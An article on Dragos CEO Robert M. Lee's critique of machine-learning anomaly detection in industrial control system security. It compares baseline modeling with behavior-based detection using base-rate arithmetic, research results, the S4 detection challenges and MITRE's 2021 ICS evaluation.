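# Robert M. Lee's criticism of AI and machine-learning claims in industrial cybersecurity

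## Lee, industrial networks and the first machine-learning security products

Robert M. Lee is the co-founder and chief executive of Dragos, a US company that sells security monitoring for power grids, factories and water systems. Since at least 2017 he has argued against relying on software that learns what is normal on an industrial network and flags whatever departs from it, a popular type of product that competes with Dragos's. He believes detection should start from how known attackers behave and that human analysts should make the decisions. His criticism began with the machine-learning products of the mid-2010s and now extends to generative AI.

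Industrial cybersecurity protects operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as turbines, pumps and production lines. The core of OT is industrial control systems (ICS), which consist of the controllers, operator screens and engineering workstations that run the equipment.

### Lee's career and commercial interest

Lee graduated from the US Air Force Academy and became a cyberwarfare officer. In *Back in Military Service*, Lee (2025) writes that he spent most of that service at the National Security Agency (NSA), where he designed and led a mission to find states breaking into industrial systems worldwide. Fortune (2018) dates his work at the NSA and US Cyber Command to 2011–2015. He also teaches at the SANS Institute, which trains security practitioners. His SANS faculty page, *Robert M. Lee*, credits him with its course on detection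 and response in industrial networks and names him lead author of its course on threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods.

After leaving the Air Force, Lee helped lead the investigation into the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. According to Dragos' biography of him, *Robert M. Lee*, this was the first cyberattack to take down an electric system. In an interview for Industrial Cyber's *Hall of Fame*, Lee said he started Dragos partly because he had watched security vendors and experts "fully misunderstand what happened".

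Lee founded Dragos in May 2016 with Jon Lavender and Justin Cavinee, two colleagues from the NSA. An earlier firm, Dragos Security LLC, dates from 2013. The new company's first outside funding, $1.2 million, went toward a service that would search customers' industrial networks for intruders (Dragos, 2016). A year later it was selling a monitoring platform, incident response and reports on attackers. The platform now also covers vulnerability management and software supply chains, among other things. By Lee's account, Dragos had nearly 500 employees in March 2025, and investors had valued it at more than $1 billion a few years earlier.

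Dragos competes with the vendors whose methods Lee criticizes, so an operator who accepts his argument is also a likelier customer.

Robert M. Lee and Rob T. Lee, a SANS veteran of more than 25 years, are different people. Dragos (2026) announced on November 4, 2026 that Rob T. Lee had become its first chief AI officer, reporting to Robert M. Lee.

### What makes an industrial network different

In a December 2017 podcast, published with a transcript in *ICS Is Serious Business (But There's No Need to Panic)* (McKeon, 2017), Lee defined a control system as one that senses something in its environment and can then change it. By this definition, an ordinary Windows PC is a control system if it shows an operator the state of a plant and sends commands to field equipment. The rugged device in the field that drives a turbine is one too.

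Much of the traffic between such machines is repetitive. At a pumping station, for example, an operator's screen might read the water pressure from a controller once a second all year, while an engineer connects a laptop twice a year to change the controller's program. Office traffic changes as staff visit new websites, install applications and travel. Plant traffic also changes during start-ups, repairs and contractor visits, but it normally varies far less.

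Industrial equipment is often old and can be fragile. Modbus, a common industrial protocol, was first used to send messages over serial cables. Engineers later wrapped the same messages in TCP, the internet's standard transport, without adding any check on who was sending them. In Automation World's *Asset Identification Cybersecurity* (2015), Lee warned against active scanning, which means sending data to a device and reading its response. A scan that is harmless to an office printer can damage a controller or knock it out of service. *Passive Analysis of Process Control Networks* (2018), a SANS paper, acknowledges the counterargument that active scanning is workable where an organization has mature security and takes precautions first.

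Industrial defenders also have few recorded attacks to learn from. Lee said in the podcast that office security relies on a vast reporting system. Firewalls, antivirus programs and intrusion detectors send data about break-ins to companies such as Microsoft and Symantec, which use it to learn about attackers. "That has never existed in ICS [industrial control systems]," he said. When Dragos (2017) described CRASHOVERRIDE, the malware that briefly cut power in Ukraine in December 2016, it counted only four known types of malware tailored to such systems. Four examples are too few to train a classifier the way a spam filter is trained, on millions of messages that people have marked as spam.

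Finally, mistakes have physical consequences. Infosec Institute's *Situational awareness and ICS Using GRASS MARLIN* ranks availability above every other requirement because a failure can cause anything from lost product to lost lives. This matters most for autonomous response, in which a security product blocks or changes activity without a person's approval. If such a product wrongly blocks a download in an office, someone tries again, but in a plant it may block an operator's order to close a valve or slow a turbine. Rob T. Lee made the same comparison when he joined Dragos, saying that an AI agent's mistake can often be rolled back on an office network but not in a water plant.

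Darktrace, a British company that sells machine-learning security software, has gone furthest in promoting this function. Its product Antigena, later renamed RESPOND, interrupts activity that the software classifies as an attack. Darktrace's *Stopped in its tracks* describes it halting previously unknown ransomware at an electronics manufacturer. Ransomware spreading through a business is much easier to judge than a suspicious command to a running machine. Still, Cox, writing as Darktrace's director of analysis in *Ripping Off the Blindfold*, made the general claim that self-learning AI can detect, investigate and autonomously respond to threats in industrial settings.

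### How passive monitoring works

Most industrial monitoring products only listen to network traffic, which avoids the dangers of scanning and blocking. An early example was CyberLens, the first product from Lee's company Dragos Security. SC Media's *Dragos Security CyberLens* called it a "completely passive listener". It cost $2,800 a year.

To listen to a network, a monitoring computer needs a copy of its traffic. Network switches, which pass messages between machines, usually have a setting that copies all traffic to a spare port. The monitoring computer can connect to that port and receive the copy without disturbing the original traffic. It can also work from recorded files, without being connected to the network at all. CyberLens's testers, which included a small flour mill, a car factory, two oil pipelines and a nuclear facility, mostly recorded traffic with equipment they already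 had and fed the files to a separate machine.

The software then decodes the messages. General-purpose network tools may show only that one address sent bytes to another. A program that supports Modbus can read the one-byte code in each message that distinguishes a request to read a value (code 3, for instance) from a command to write one (code 6). CyberLens could do this for about half a dozen protocols in 2015; Darktrace's *DETECT/OT Product Brief* now advertises more than 100.

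The product uses the decoded messages to build a list of devices and a map of which ones communicate with each other. Many operators have no accurate inventory, so this step is useful even without an attack. The NSA released a free tool, GRASSMARLIN, that did little else. Because the product only listens, it cannot list a device that sends no messages, or one whose messages never cross a switch it is copying from.

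CyberLens kept traffic statistics and let users scroll back through time to look for changes, but it largely left them to judge those changes. Anomaly detection automates that work by raising an alert when activity departs from a baseline, a record or model of the network's normal activity.

The simplest baseline is a table of known communications. One row might record that the operator's screen sends read requests to controller B, and the product treats anything without a row as new. A statistical baseline also learns how often each kind of message occurs, at what hours and in what quantity, and scores new activity by how improbable it looks. Someone must then choose the threshold for an alert. A strict threshold makes the product report every small oddity, while a loose one may let it miss an intruder whose activity looks only slightly unusual. The product must also learn its baseline from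 real traffic, and if an intruder is already present during that period, the intruder's activity becomes part of the baseline.

The alert may show only that a laptop has sent controller B a write command for the first time. An analyst still has to find out whose laptop it was. Dragos later classed this kind of modeling as one of four types of threat detection.

### Darktrace's "immune system"

Machine-learning specialists and former intelligence officials founded Darktrace in 2013. The company already sold self-learning software for office networks when, on January 27, 2015, Darktrace (2015) announced that Drax, which generated 7–8% of Britain's electricity, was testing a version for industrial control systems. The software modeled the normal behavior of the networked machines and looked for deviations. Darktrace called its mathematics Bayesian, which broadly means that the software revises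 its probability estimates as new data arrives.

The product went on sale three months later as the Industrial Immune System. In the launch release of April 29, Darktrace (2015) said the product would form an adaptive "pattern of life" for machines, networks and users and detect threats that nobody had identified before, which the company called a world first. The name reflects the sales argument that the product, like a body fighting a new germ, can respond to an unfamiliar threat because it can tell what belongs and what does not. Darktrace made stronger claims as the market grew. In Eureka's *Using machine learning to identify cyber campaigns targeting critical infrastructure*, an executive of Darktrace's industrial business called the product the "first and only proven machine learning technology" able to detect emerging attacks on OT, including slow, quiet ones and "unknown unknowns".

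There is a serious argument behind the slogans, and it applies better to industrial networks than to office networks. A signature, a pattern that matches a known piece of malware, works only after someone has caught and studied that malware. Only four specimens are known in this field, so the list of signatures is very short. Darktrace's *Rethinking Signature-Based Detection for Power Utility Cybersecurity* adds that attackers build grid malware to order, that signatures rarely carry over from one utility to another, and that they miss insiders who misuse legitimate access. Comparing traffic against a baseline of normal activity doesn't require prior knowledge of an attack. At the pumping station, a write command from an unfamiliar machine at three in the morning would stand out against months of identical read requests, whoever sent it and whatever tool they used.

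Lee's account of the 2015 attack in Ukraine gives the argument some support. He said in the podcast that the attackers used the operators' equipment against them and did not depend on software vulnerabilities. A defender looking only for known exploits would therefore have been looking for the wrong thing.

But the argument shows only that a change will be visible. The machine at three in the morning may belong to a contractor replacing a failed part, and that visit can look the same in the software as an attacker's. How well the method works therefore depends on how many alerts an operator receives and what share of them point to a real attack. Darktrace gave neither number in its 2015 announcements, nor did it describe an attack that the product had caught at Drax. It reported adoption instead. Drax extended the software from its office network to its control systems, and *Industrial Immune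 System Increasingly Deployed to Protect Critical Infrastructure* named the City of Las Vegas and a Californian utility as additional users. In the launch release, Drax's operations director praised the new view into its production environments but also said that "nothing is fool-proof" in protecting such systems.

The promise to catch slow attacks deserves particular caution. Darktrace's *Self-Learning AI for Industrial Control Systems* describes a baseline that keeps evolving, which the product needs in order to tolerate new equipment and working habits. But a model that adapts to gradual change may also learn to treat a slow-moving intruder's activity as normal.

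### Lee's early remarks on automation and AI

Others had complained about this kind of marketing before Lee. In *Secure Because Math*, Pinto (2014) told the Black Hat security conference that machine learning was a powerful set of tools that did not fit every problem. By the RSA trade show of February 2017, according to The CyberWire's *If I only had a brain…* (2017), countless companies were selling AI or machine learning, many as a "game changer".

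Lee was also skeptical on his early blog, but about other things. He attacked hyped stories of cyberattacks on infrastructure, and in one post he complained that the "minimum viable products" that startups were selling to critical infrastructure were increasingly "just mislabeled BETA tests".

Lee's first dated statements on automation, in two papers from 2016, are mild and do not attack AI vendors. In February, he and a second Lee, who became his colleague at Dragos a decade later, wrote *The Who, What, Where, When, Why and How of Effective Threat Hunting* (Lee and Lee, 2016), about searching for intruders who have already got past a network's defenses. The paper recommends automating repeatable tasks and lists machine learning among the useful tools, but says the work will always need human analysts "with instincts and inquisitive minds". *Generating Hypotheses for Successful Threat Hunting*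 (Lee and Bianco, 2016), from August, says hunters should rely heavily on machines, but a person has to form the hypothesis that guides the search.

Dragos drew a sharper contrast once it had a platform to sell. Its funding announcement of August 14, 2017, set its approach against "anomaly detection" and the other machine-learning products then reaching the market. The company said it would "codify human experience facing human adversaries", turning what its analysts knew of attackers' methods into detection rules. This wording is the company's, and Lee's own quotation in the press release is about protecting civilization. Lee was milder in an undated interview with R Street, a Washington think tank, saying he was "good with machine learning" inside a product but objected to vendors "over-pitching" it as what set them apart.

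Dale Peterson, a longtime commentator on industrial security, called the market for ICS anomaly detection "insanely crowded" after hearing almost every vendor claim to have the best product (Peterson, 2017, *2017 Articles*). That year he invited Lee onto his podcast to discuss how an operator should choose among more than 25 options.

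## 2017–2018: Lee's case for detecting attacker behavior

In a SANS webcast on November 21, 2017, *The Four Types of Threat Detection for ICS Security*, Lee (2017) divided detection into configuration, modeling, indicators and behavioral analytics. He advertised the talk as help for companies choosing a technology "before they invest poorly" and as a showcase for the Dragos platform and three other Dragos offerings.

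Dragos published the scheme in July 2018 as a white paper, *The Four Types of Threat Detection*, in response to what it called "a considerable amount of market confusion" about the types and their uses (Dragos, 2018). Lee and a colleague, Sergio Caltagirone, presented it again in a webinar that December.

### The four types

Configuration detection raises an alert when a system departs from a setup that people have specified. In *How to Apply the Four Types of Threat Detection*, an undated editorial she wrote as a Dragos analyst, Larson gives the example of a field controller that exchanges messages with one engineering workstation, always through the same network port. The software raises an alert if the workstation starts communicating in some other way. Larson writes that this method could, in theory, expose all malicious activity. But someone must know the plant in detail to write the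 specification, and must revise it whenever engineers modify the system. In *The Four Types of OT Threat Detection in The Dragos Platform*, Dragos detection engineer Pahl (2025) adds that this method usually finds a weakness that an attacker could use, not an attack in progress.

Dragos calls anomaly detection "modeling." Unlike configuration detection, it doesn't require an engineer to write down what is normal, and it can catch an unfamiliar attack, as in the pumping-station example. Lee and Dragos based their case on its weaknesses, which include false positives.

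Indicator detection looks for specific traces of known attacks, such as a file hash or an internet address. Defenders can start using a new indicator quickly, and a match points the analyst to a known threat. But someone must have seen the attack first, and the attacker can switch to a new address or alter the file. In *Threat Analytics and Activity Groups*, a post on Dragos's blog, Slowik (2018) writes that most indicators collected after an intrusion are specific to that target and have "almost no value whatsoever" for catching new intrusions.

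Threat behavior analytics are rules that describe how attackers operate, whatever files or addresses they use. Slowik's example concerns DYMALLOY, Dragos's name for a group that took pictures of operators' screens and sent them out of the industrial network to learn about the plant. His rule triggers an alert when an image file with the metadata of a screenshot leaves the industrial network, whichever program took the picture. If an analyst adds a condition, such as signs of malware that DYMALLOY uses, the alert points to a particular group and its likely next steps. However, the narrower rule will miss other groups that do the same thing.

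Many behavior rules describe a sequence of actions. In Larson's example, someone connects to the network remotely, creates new login credentials and uses them, downloads a file to an engineering workstation, and then tries to log in to a controller. A contractor might do any one of these things on an ordinary day, but together they look much more like an intrusion.

### The case against relying on modeling

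In SearchSecurity's 2018 interview at the RSA Conference, *Dragos' Robert Lee explains why ICS security isn't all doom and gloom*, Lee described competitors who run a machine-learning model over network data to find anomalies, and said, "That's nice, but that doesn't actually work with ICS security." He cited no test results. His reason was that defenders should learn from what attackers do in industrial networks instead of guessing from experience of office security.

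One of the more detailed objections from Dragos and its staff was that an anomaly alert gives analysts little context, which slows triage (deciding which alerts deserve attention). A behavior alert identifies a type of malicious activity and its place in an attack, so the analyst has some idea of what to check next. Slowik considered anomaly detection so weak on this point that he left it out of his discussion.

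Lee described to R Street a case that shows how misleading an anomaly can be. Controllers at several substations were acting on commands that the power company had not sent, and the voltage was changing. The company feared a state attack. Dragos's investigators traced the problem to an old software bug that had never been triggered before. But the case is also evidence against behavior rules, because the company was alarmed partly by the resemblance to earlier attacks.

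Legitimate changes also set off alarms. Lee told R Street that the idea of "super stable" plants is "just not the reality". Equipment makers and contractors keep adding and updating things, and one company may run 3,000 substations. Even a network that changes less than an office network can produce more anomalies than a small security team can handle. Dragos' *Mapping Industrial Cybersecurity Threats to MITRE ATT&CK for ICS* (2020) mentions "significant volumes of anomalies daily" and tired analysts but gives no count.

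Larson and Pahl warn that an intruder may already be present while the product learns its baseline. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) have since measured the effect in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They trained 11 detectors on sensor records from a water-treatment testbed, then added attack records to the supposedly normal training data and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of attack records caught.

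When the added attack records equaled 1% of the clean data, the score of a neural network that reads sequences fell from 0.88 to 0.44. The score of a method that compares each reading with its nearest neighbors fell from 0.85 to 0.34. Four other detectors' scores never fell by more than 0.07, even at 10%, but they had started lower. One of the four, Isolation Forest, had no drop in its score, but it missed 42% of attack records even after clean training. The objection is therefore serious for some products and nearly irrelevant to others, and a buyer cannot tell which from a score on clean data.

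A clean baseline can also become outdated as the plant's operation changes. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) lists this among the reasons that detectors miss attacks. Retraining the model of normal operation would fix this, but the model could also learn an intruder's activity as normal.

Dragos saw some value in modeling. Its 2018 white paper states that "there is no best type" and calls modeling a good approach for finding novel attacks if the operator is "willing to spend significant effort". This is much milder than Lee's remark of the same year that such models do not work. Dragos was more critical by April 2020, when it called anomalies "a weak form of threat detection in and of itself", useful mainly for supporting other methods and for giving analysts somewhere to search.

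### TRISIS through the four types

In 2017, attackers used malware called TRISIS against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers shut down a process when it becomes dangerous, and Lee believes the attackers probably meant to kill people. Pahl uses the case to show what each type of detection could have caught. The last column below adds what the defenders would have needed beforehand.

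| Type | What it could have flagged | What the defenders needed |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A safety controller in a state that allowed changes to its program over the network | A specification of the correct state |
| Modeling | Unexpected contact with the safety controller, or an attempt to reprogram it while the plant was running | A baseline of the controller's normal activity |
| Indicators | Files and addresses linked to TRISIS | Evidence from an earlier victim |
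| Threat behavior | Entry to the network, movement between machines and attempted reprogramming, linked as one sequence | Rules describing those steps |

Pahl had the benefit of hindsight, since he was writing eight years later and knew which device the attackers had chosen and how they reached it. Dragos could extract indicators only after someone had found the malware. Defenders would also have needed foresight to write a behavior rule for the final step, because by Pahl's account TRISIS was the first attack on industrial safety systems. The earlier steps were more familiar, and a rule might have caught them.

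TRISIS therefore counts against dismissing modeling. A configuration rule or a learned baseline could have raised an alert at the first victim without any knowledge of the malware, though an analyst would still have had to work out whether the alert was caused by an engineer doing maintenance.

Lee's own account suggests that the choice of method was not the main problem. In *Claims of a Cyber Attack on Iran's Abadan Oil Refinery*, Lee (2019) wrote that the attack was "perfectly detectable through a variety of detection approaches", but the site was not doing any detection specific to industrial systems. The first use of TRISIS failed and shut the plant down. Engineers looked for the cause, did not find the attack and restarted the plant, which gave the attackers another opportunity. Even a vague anomaly alert about the safety controller would have helped engineers trying to explain the shutdown.

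### Rare attacks and false alarms

The strongest technical argument against relying on anomaly alerts is that attacks have a low base rate, meaning they are rare among the events a product examines. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Lee or Dragos.

Suppose a network produces 10 million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. An anomaly detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It produces about 10 true alerts (0.99 × 10 = 9.9) and about 10,000 false ones (0.001 × 9,999,990). Its precision, the share of alerts that point to a real attack, is 9.9 ÷ 10,009.9, or about 0.1%. An analyst would have to examine roughly a thousand alerts for each real one.

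Now suppose a behavior rule catches 6 of the 10 malicious events and raises one false alert. Its precision is 6 ÷ 7, or about 86%. The analyst may find the 4 missed events by investigating if they belong to the same intrusion as the other 6, but a separate intrusion that used unfamiliar methods will go unnoticed.

The comparison shows why a low false-positive rate matters more than a few extra points of detection, but it assumes that the behavior rule produces only one false alert in 10 million events. That rate, 0.00001%, is ten thousand times lower than the anomaly detector's. On its *Threat Detection* product page, Dragos advertises fewer notifications and false positives than purely anomaly-based methods. Whether a particular rule produces fewer false positives depends on how often harmless activity matches it.

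This problem long predates Dragos. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even for a detector that caught every intrusion, only about two-thirds of alarms would be real if it wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, and about 2% if it wrongly flagged one in 1,000. Axelsson expected that at the higher rate nobody would care when the alarm went off.

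Axelsson doubted that even rules written by people could keep false alarms to one in 100,000 while catching at least half of all intrusions. He also warned that making a pattern more general to catch more variations increases the risk of false alarms. Slowik's broad screenshot rule faces the same trade-off, because an engineer who emails a picture of a screen to a supplier would set it off.

*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) asked why machine learning had succeeded in other fields but rarely in working intrusion detection systems. It argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding something new, and that errors do more harm in security than in fields like book recommendation. It also described a "semantic gap" between finding an anomaly and giving an operator a report to act on. Dragos, founded years later, made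 essentially the same complaint about missing context.

Recent research has not removed the difficulty. The illustration's false-positive rate of 0.1% is low by published standards. *Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Based on Cross-Domain Representation Learning* (2025) reports a rate of 3.07% for its own model, the lowest among the models it compares. At 10 million events a day, that would mean about 307,000 false alerts daily.

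But the number of false alerts also depends on how many decisions a detector makes. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested detectors that examine sensor readings and commands every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. For these detectors, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, which a control room could plausibly handle. Network products can also reduce the number of alerts by grouping related ones. Pahl describes Dragos's platform combining many minor events on one machine into a single, more serious alert.

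Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory in the US, altered recorded data to imitate attacks on a simulated chemical plant and on a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. He compared 11 detectors at the 0.1% rate. In the main comparison, the best of the older statistical methods flagged practically every altered sample in six of seven attack types on the simulator and in five of the seven at the facility. The neural networks did far worse when moved to real data. Detection of one attack type, a slow drift in sensor readings, fell from essentially complete on the simulator to 10% at the facility. Both the statistical methods and the neural networks missed an attack that replayed old readings in place of live ones.

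A detection rate from a simulator is therefore poor evidence of how a product will perform in a plant, particularly if the product uses a neural network. But simple statistical baselines held up well, which is a reason not to dismiss anomaly detection in general. The experiment does not settle Lee's dispute with the vendors, because Blakely tested sensor data, not network traffic, and did not compare the detectors with behavior rules. The real facility's records also contained no start-ups or shutdowns, when legitimate changes would be most likely to cause false alarms.

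### The limits of behavior rules

Writing behavior rules takes expert labor. *Detection Engineering in Industrial Control Systems* (McFail, Hanna and Rebori-Carretero, 2021) describes how MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, wrote such rules using the 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid. MITRE had attack and defense specialists work together and researched how each technique could be carried out. Some of the rules were nearly ready for use, and others were only proofs of concept. Dragos itself acknowledged in 2020 that behaviors are much harder to put into operation than anomalies or indicators.

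Few plants could do this work themselves. Lee told SearchSecurity that small utilities could not match the security spending of large companies, and that the IT person at a small cooperative probably also mows the lawn. The method is still practical because a vendor can write the rules once and sell them to many plants. That also favors Dragos, which Lee called in the same interview "literally the only company in our space" with a dedicated industrial threat-intelligence team.

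A more basic limit is that behavior rules cannot directly detect new tradecraft, meaning methods that no analyst has seen or anticipated. Dragos concedes this in the 2018 white paper but argues that attackers do not invent every step of an intrusion, so defenders can catch a familiar step and investigate from there. This argument is reasonable for long intrusions with many steps. It works less well if the familiar steps happen where nobody is monitoring, such as on a contractor's own computer.

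Missing data makes that a practical concern. MITRE also maintains ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of techniques attackers have used against industrial systems. Dragos estimated in 2020 that network traffic alone could reveal about 62% of these techniques, and that another 17% were reliably visible only in data collected from the machines themselves. The catalogue is also incomplete, because many operators cannot see what happened in their networks and those that can often keep it private.

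Behavior rules and baselines are also harder to separate in practice than in the scheme. One of Slowik's rules raises an alert on "new use" of a remote administration tool between two machines, which software can recognize only if it has a record of earlier use. MITRE's *TTP-Based Hunting* (2021), a guide to searching for attackers by their methods, advises teams to work with a system's owners to baseline the harmless activity that might trigger their rules. Without that local knowledge, a behavior rule may produce the same unexplained alerts as an anomaly detector.

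Behavior detection is partly automated. Larson writes that it "cannot be automated", but the white paper defines an analytic as "threat detection by machine", and Lee described Dragos's analytics to R Street as advanced queries that run across its system. These statements are consistent if Larson means that writing the rules cannot be automated. In these years, people studied attacks and wrote the rules, software applied the rules to the traffic, a step Lee was happy to automate, and people investigated the alerts.

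## From 2018: Public tests and the vendors' replies

Good tests could have settled much of the argument between Lee and his competitors. Two public tests took place at S4, an industrial-security conference that Dale Peterson runs in Miami, and a third at MITRE in 2021. None of the three measured how many false alarms a product would produce in a working plant, the point on which Lee's case depends most.

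### The 2018 challenge at S4

Four vendors entered the first ICS Detection Challenge in January 2018: Gravwell and three specialists in industrial networks (Claroty, Nozomi Networks and Security Matters). Dragos did not enter. The organizers took recorded traffic from a company that runs oil and gas pipelines and terminals, removed identifying details and added attacks of their own.

The first task was to list the company's devices. Peterson (2018) reports in *Asset Identification and Inventory* that the three industrial vendors each found a high percentage of the devices, roughly 750 by network address, but could name the product model for only about 50. Claroty scored 23 points and the other two 20 each. All three missed the Siemens controllers at the tank farms because the recordings did not include traffic to that part of the network.

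The second task was to find 19 planted incidents, worth 47 points in all. Claroty won again with 24 points, ahead of Nozomi and Security Matters with 22 each. These totals include bonus points for real problems that the organizers had not planted, such as a device making BitTorrent requests to the internet. On the planted incidents alone, the best score was 19 out of 47. Peterson (2018) reports in *Detect Cyber Attacks & Incidents* that the competitors found fewer than half of the planted incidents.

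Results depended heavily on how well a product could read the protocol, because a product has to read a command to determine what it does, whether it relies on a baseline or on behavior rules. The industrial products caught most attacks on Rockwell controllers, which are very common, but had no success with less widely used devices. Gravwell found attacks hidden in Modbus messages that the three specialists missed, because one of its staff had written an unusually detailed Modbus decoder.

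Peterson was unhappy with the scoring. Claroty won by submitting many answers with little detail. One of its answers was simply "TCP Ports were scanned". By comparison, Nozomi named the machine doing the scanning, which was the most important server in the pipeline's control system, and counted 101 connection attempts in under ten seconds. The scoring did not reward the context that Dragos's staff found missing from anomaly alerts. In Peterson's view, the top three finished "in a clump".

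The runners-up had their own explanations. Forescout's *A Founder's Perspective On The S4 ICS Detection Challenge*, by a founder of Security Matters, points out that Forescout's product scored in nine of ten incident categories and Claroty's in only five. Nozomi Networks objected that its software had only 50 minutes of traffic to learn from, when it normally has between two days and two weeks. The complaint is fair because a product cannot learn a pipeline's normal activity at night or at a shift change from less than an hour of traffic, so the result understates what a learned baseline can do.

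### The 2019 challenge and Lee's commentary

The organizers prepared a much harder test for January 2019. They collected 400 GB of traffic from a mining company, and a consultant at Deloitte spent more than 400 hours anonymizing it and inserting attacks. Some of the attacks were steps in one larger incident, and the judges would look at how well each product connected them. Competitors would have eight hours, so that the results would reflect the software rather than its operators' skill.

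Hardly any vendors took part. About 25 declined, including Nozomi and Forescout, which by then owned Security Matters. Claroty signed up in October but withdrew at the end of the year, fearing that competitors who had stayed away would exploit any weak result. Peterson had some sympathy because he had watched Claroty itself oversell its win in 2018. In *Post Game Analysis S4 ICS Detection Challenge*, Peterson (2019) suspects that the market leaders saw little to gain and that most of the others knew they would do badly, though he presents this as opinion.

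That left Dragos, Kaspersky and a team from an industrial operator using open-source tools. Peterson dropped the inventory task and the judging. He gave the teams 130 GB of recordings late on a Friday and asked for a score sheet and a video by the following Wednesday. The recordings covered about 45 minutes of partial traffic from one mine, and the teams received no separate record of normal operation.

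The videos showed only partial detection of the incident. Kaspersky found events in more areas of the mine's systems but presented them as five separate incidents. Dragos followed the attacker from step to step and displayed the path in its product. Peterson could not tell how much of this came from the product and how much from the analysts, since the teams had days instead of hours. He also noted that Dragos had hired a large share of the field's best analysts.

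Lee commented on the results in a live thread. He treated the event as a test of vendors' claims and said that analysis at the site "doesn't require ML".

Dragos's result is consistent with Lee's argument, since he and his staff had said behavior analytics were for connecting the steps of an attack. But his company was one of the competitors, nobody scored the entries, and skilled people with several days to work could have connected the steps by hand. The event was also a poor test of machine learning, because a product that learns a baseline can learn almost nothing from a blind 45-minute recording that already contains the attack. Experts evidently could trace much of an attack without such a baseline. It is unknown whether a product with a well-trained baseline would have found the attack sooner, or found the parts they missed.

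Peterson's main lesson was about the volume of data. Dragos had bought special hardware just to take in the traffic at the planned rate, and even the reduced set kept several analysts busy. An operator with 20 such mines would receive that much data continuously. Whatever method it uses, software has to discard most of the data before a person looks at any of it.

Peterson did not expect to hold another challenge unless vendors asked for one.

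### MITRE's 2021 evaluation

MITRE Engenuity, an offshoot of MITRE, ran a more orderly test in 2021. MITRE lists the participants as Armis, Claroty, Dragos, Microsoft and the Institute for Information Industry, a Taiwanese research organization, and says they paid for the evaluation. Microsoft's entry came from CyberX, an industrial-security vendor it had bought.

The testers imitated the group behind TRISIS, the malware used against a Saudi plant's safety controllers. Industrial Cyber's *MITRE Engenuity analyses five cybersecurity products for ability to handle Triton malware* describes the laboratory, which had real controllers and Windows computers running a simulated industrial burner. Every vendor's equipment received the same network traffic at the same time, and products that could use Windows logs also received them.

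MITRE divided the attack into 100 small actions, called sub-steps. A sub-step counted as visible if the product recorded it in any form, even as raw data. It counted toward "analytic coverage" only if the product added some explanation, such as the attack technique involved. Dragos' *A Guide to Understanding the 2021 MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluations for ICS* (2021) reproduces the results:

| Participant | Sub-steps scored | Visible | Explained (analytic coverage) |
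|---|---|---|---|
| Armis | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Claroty | 50 | 45 | 25 |
| Dragos | 100 | 93 | 63 |
| Institute for Information Industry | 100 | 72 | 25 |
| Microsoft | 100 | 96 | 33 |

Claroty's product examined only network traffic, so MITRE scored it on half the sub-steps.

MITRE named no winner, which allowed two vendors to claim first place. *Microsoft scores highest in threat visibility coverage for MITRE ATT&CK for ICS* (pneray, 2021) advertised the 96% and credited the product's "behavioral analytics", which need a learning period. Dragos' *MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluations for ICS* (2021) advertised the 63% as validation of its "intel-driven approach".

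Dragos has the stronger case on the disputed point. Microsoft's product detected slightly more of the attack than Dragos's but provided explanations for about half as much of it, and analysts need explanations to decide what to do. This result is the best public evidence for Lee's colleagues' argument that detection based on attackers' methods gives more useful alerts.

MITRE's test is still weak evidence for choosing a product. None of its measures counted false alarms, and a laboratory with two controllers has few of the contractors, repairs and equipment changes that cause them. The vendors also knew the scenario in advance. TRISIS had been public for more than three years, and Dragos had studied the group behind it closely, so the test favored rules written from past attacks. It could not show how any product would handle unfamiliar methods, and Dragos concedes that such rules are weakest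 against those.

In *Evaluating the ICS ATT&CK Evaluations*, Peterson (2021) described the exercise as professional but the result as predictable. All five products detected the key elements of the attack, as he had told MITRE the year before that they would. "Detection products will detect known attack tactics and techniques. Water is wet," he wrote. He proposed that any further round use an attack that the vendors had not seen and that some products would probably miss.

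One of Dragos's failures shows that behavior rules also need local adjustment. Its rule for detecting an attacker who probes many machines in quick succession did not trigger because the test network had too few machines to reach the threshold. Dragos responded by letting customers set such thresholds for each network. Otis Alexander, who led the evaluation, said in SC Magazine's *ICS security evaluations may help improve detection of subtle attack clues* that he hoped vendors would do more anomaly detection on values in the physical process itself.

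### How Darktrace and Nozomi defend anomaly detection

Darktrace has made the least compromising defense. In *Why Asset Visibility and Signature-Based Threat Detection Fall Short in ICS Security*, Macre (2025) writes for the company that operators spend too much on listing their devices and matching known threats. He argues that signatures can detect only threats that someone has already identified elsewhere, and that attackers spend long periods inside an industrial network studying its conditions, so the next attack is unlikely to resemble the last. He adds that signature systems need constant tuning yet still regularly produce false positives and miss attacks. He recommends anomaly detection on the core parts of the network, which he says adapts to change without constant manual work and shows how devices behave.

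The first argument is correct but does not apply to Lee's position, because signatures are not his preferred method. Dragos's staff were just as dismissive of files and addresses from past attacks. Macre does not discuss behavior rules, which can catch new malware if the attacker uses it in familiar ways.

Macre's point about patient attackers can also support the case for behavior rules. An attacker who spends months in a network takes many steps, any of which could match a rule, while a baseline that keeps adapting may come to treat those steps as normal. Macre also gives no alert counts or error rates for either method, so his claim that Darktrace avoids "overwhelming your team with false positives" has no more public support than Dragos's similar claim.

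Nozomi Networks' *What's the Difference Between Threat Detection and Anomaly Detection in OT?* recommends using both rules for known threats and learned baselines for the rest. It says that industrial networks are relatively static, so accurate baselines are much easier to establish than on an office network. Lee had told R Street the opposite about the plants he knew. Both may be right about some sites, since a single pumping station and a utility with 3,000 substations differ greatly in how often something changes.

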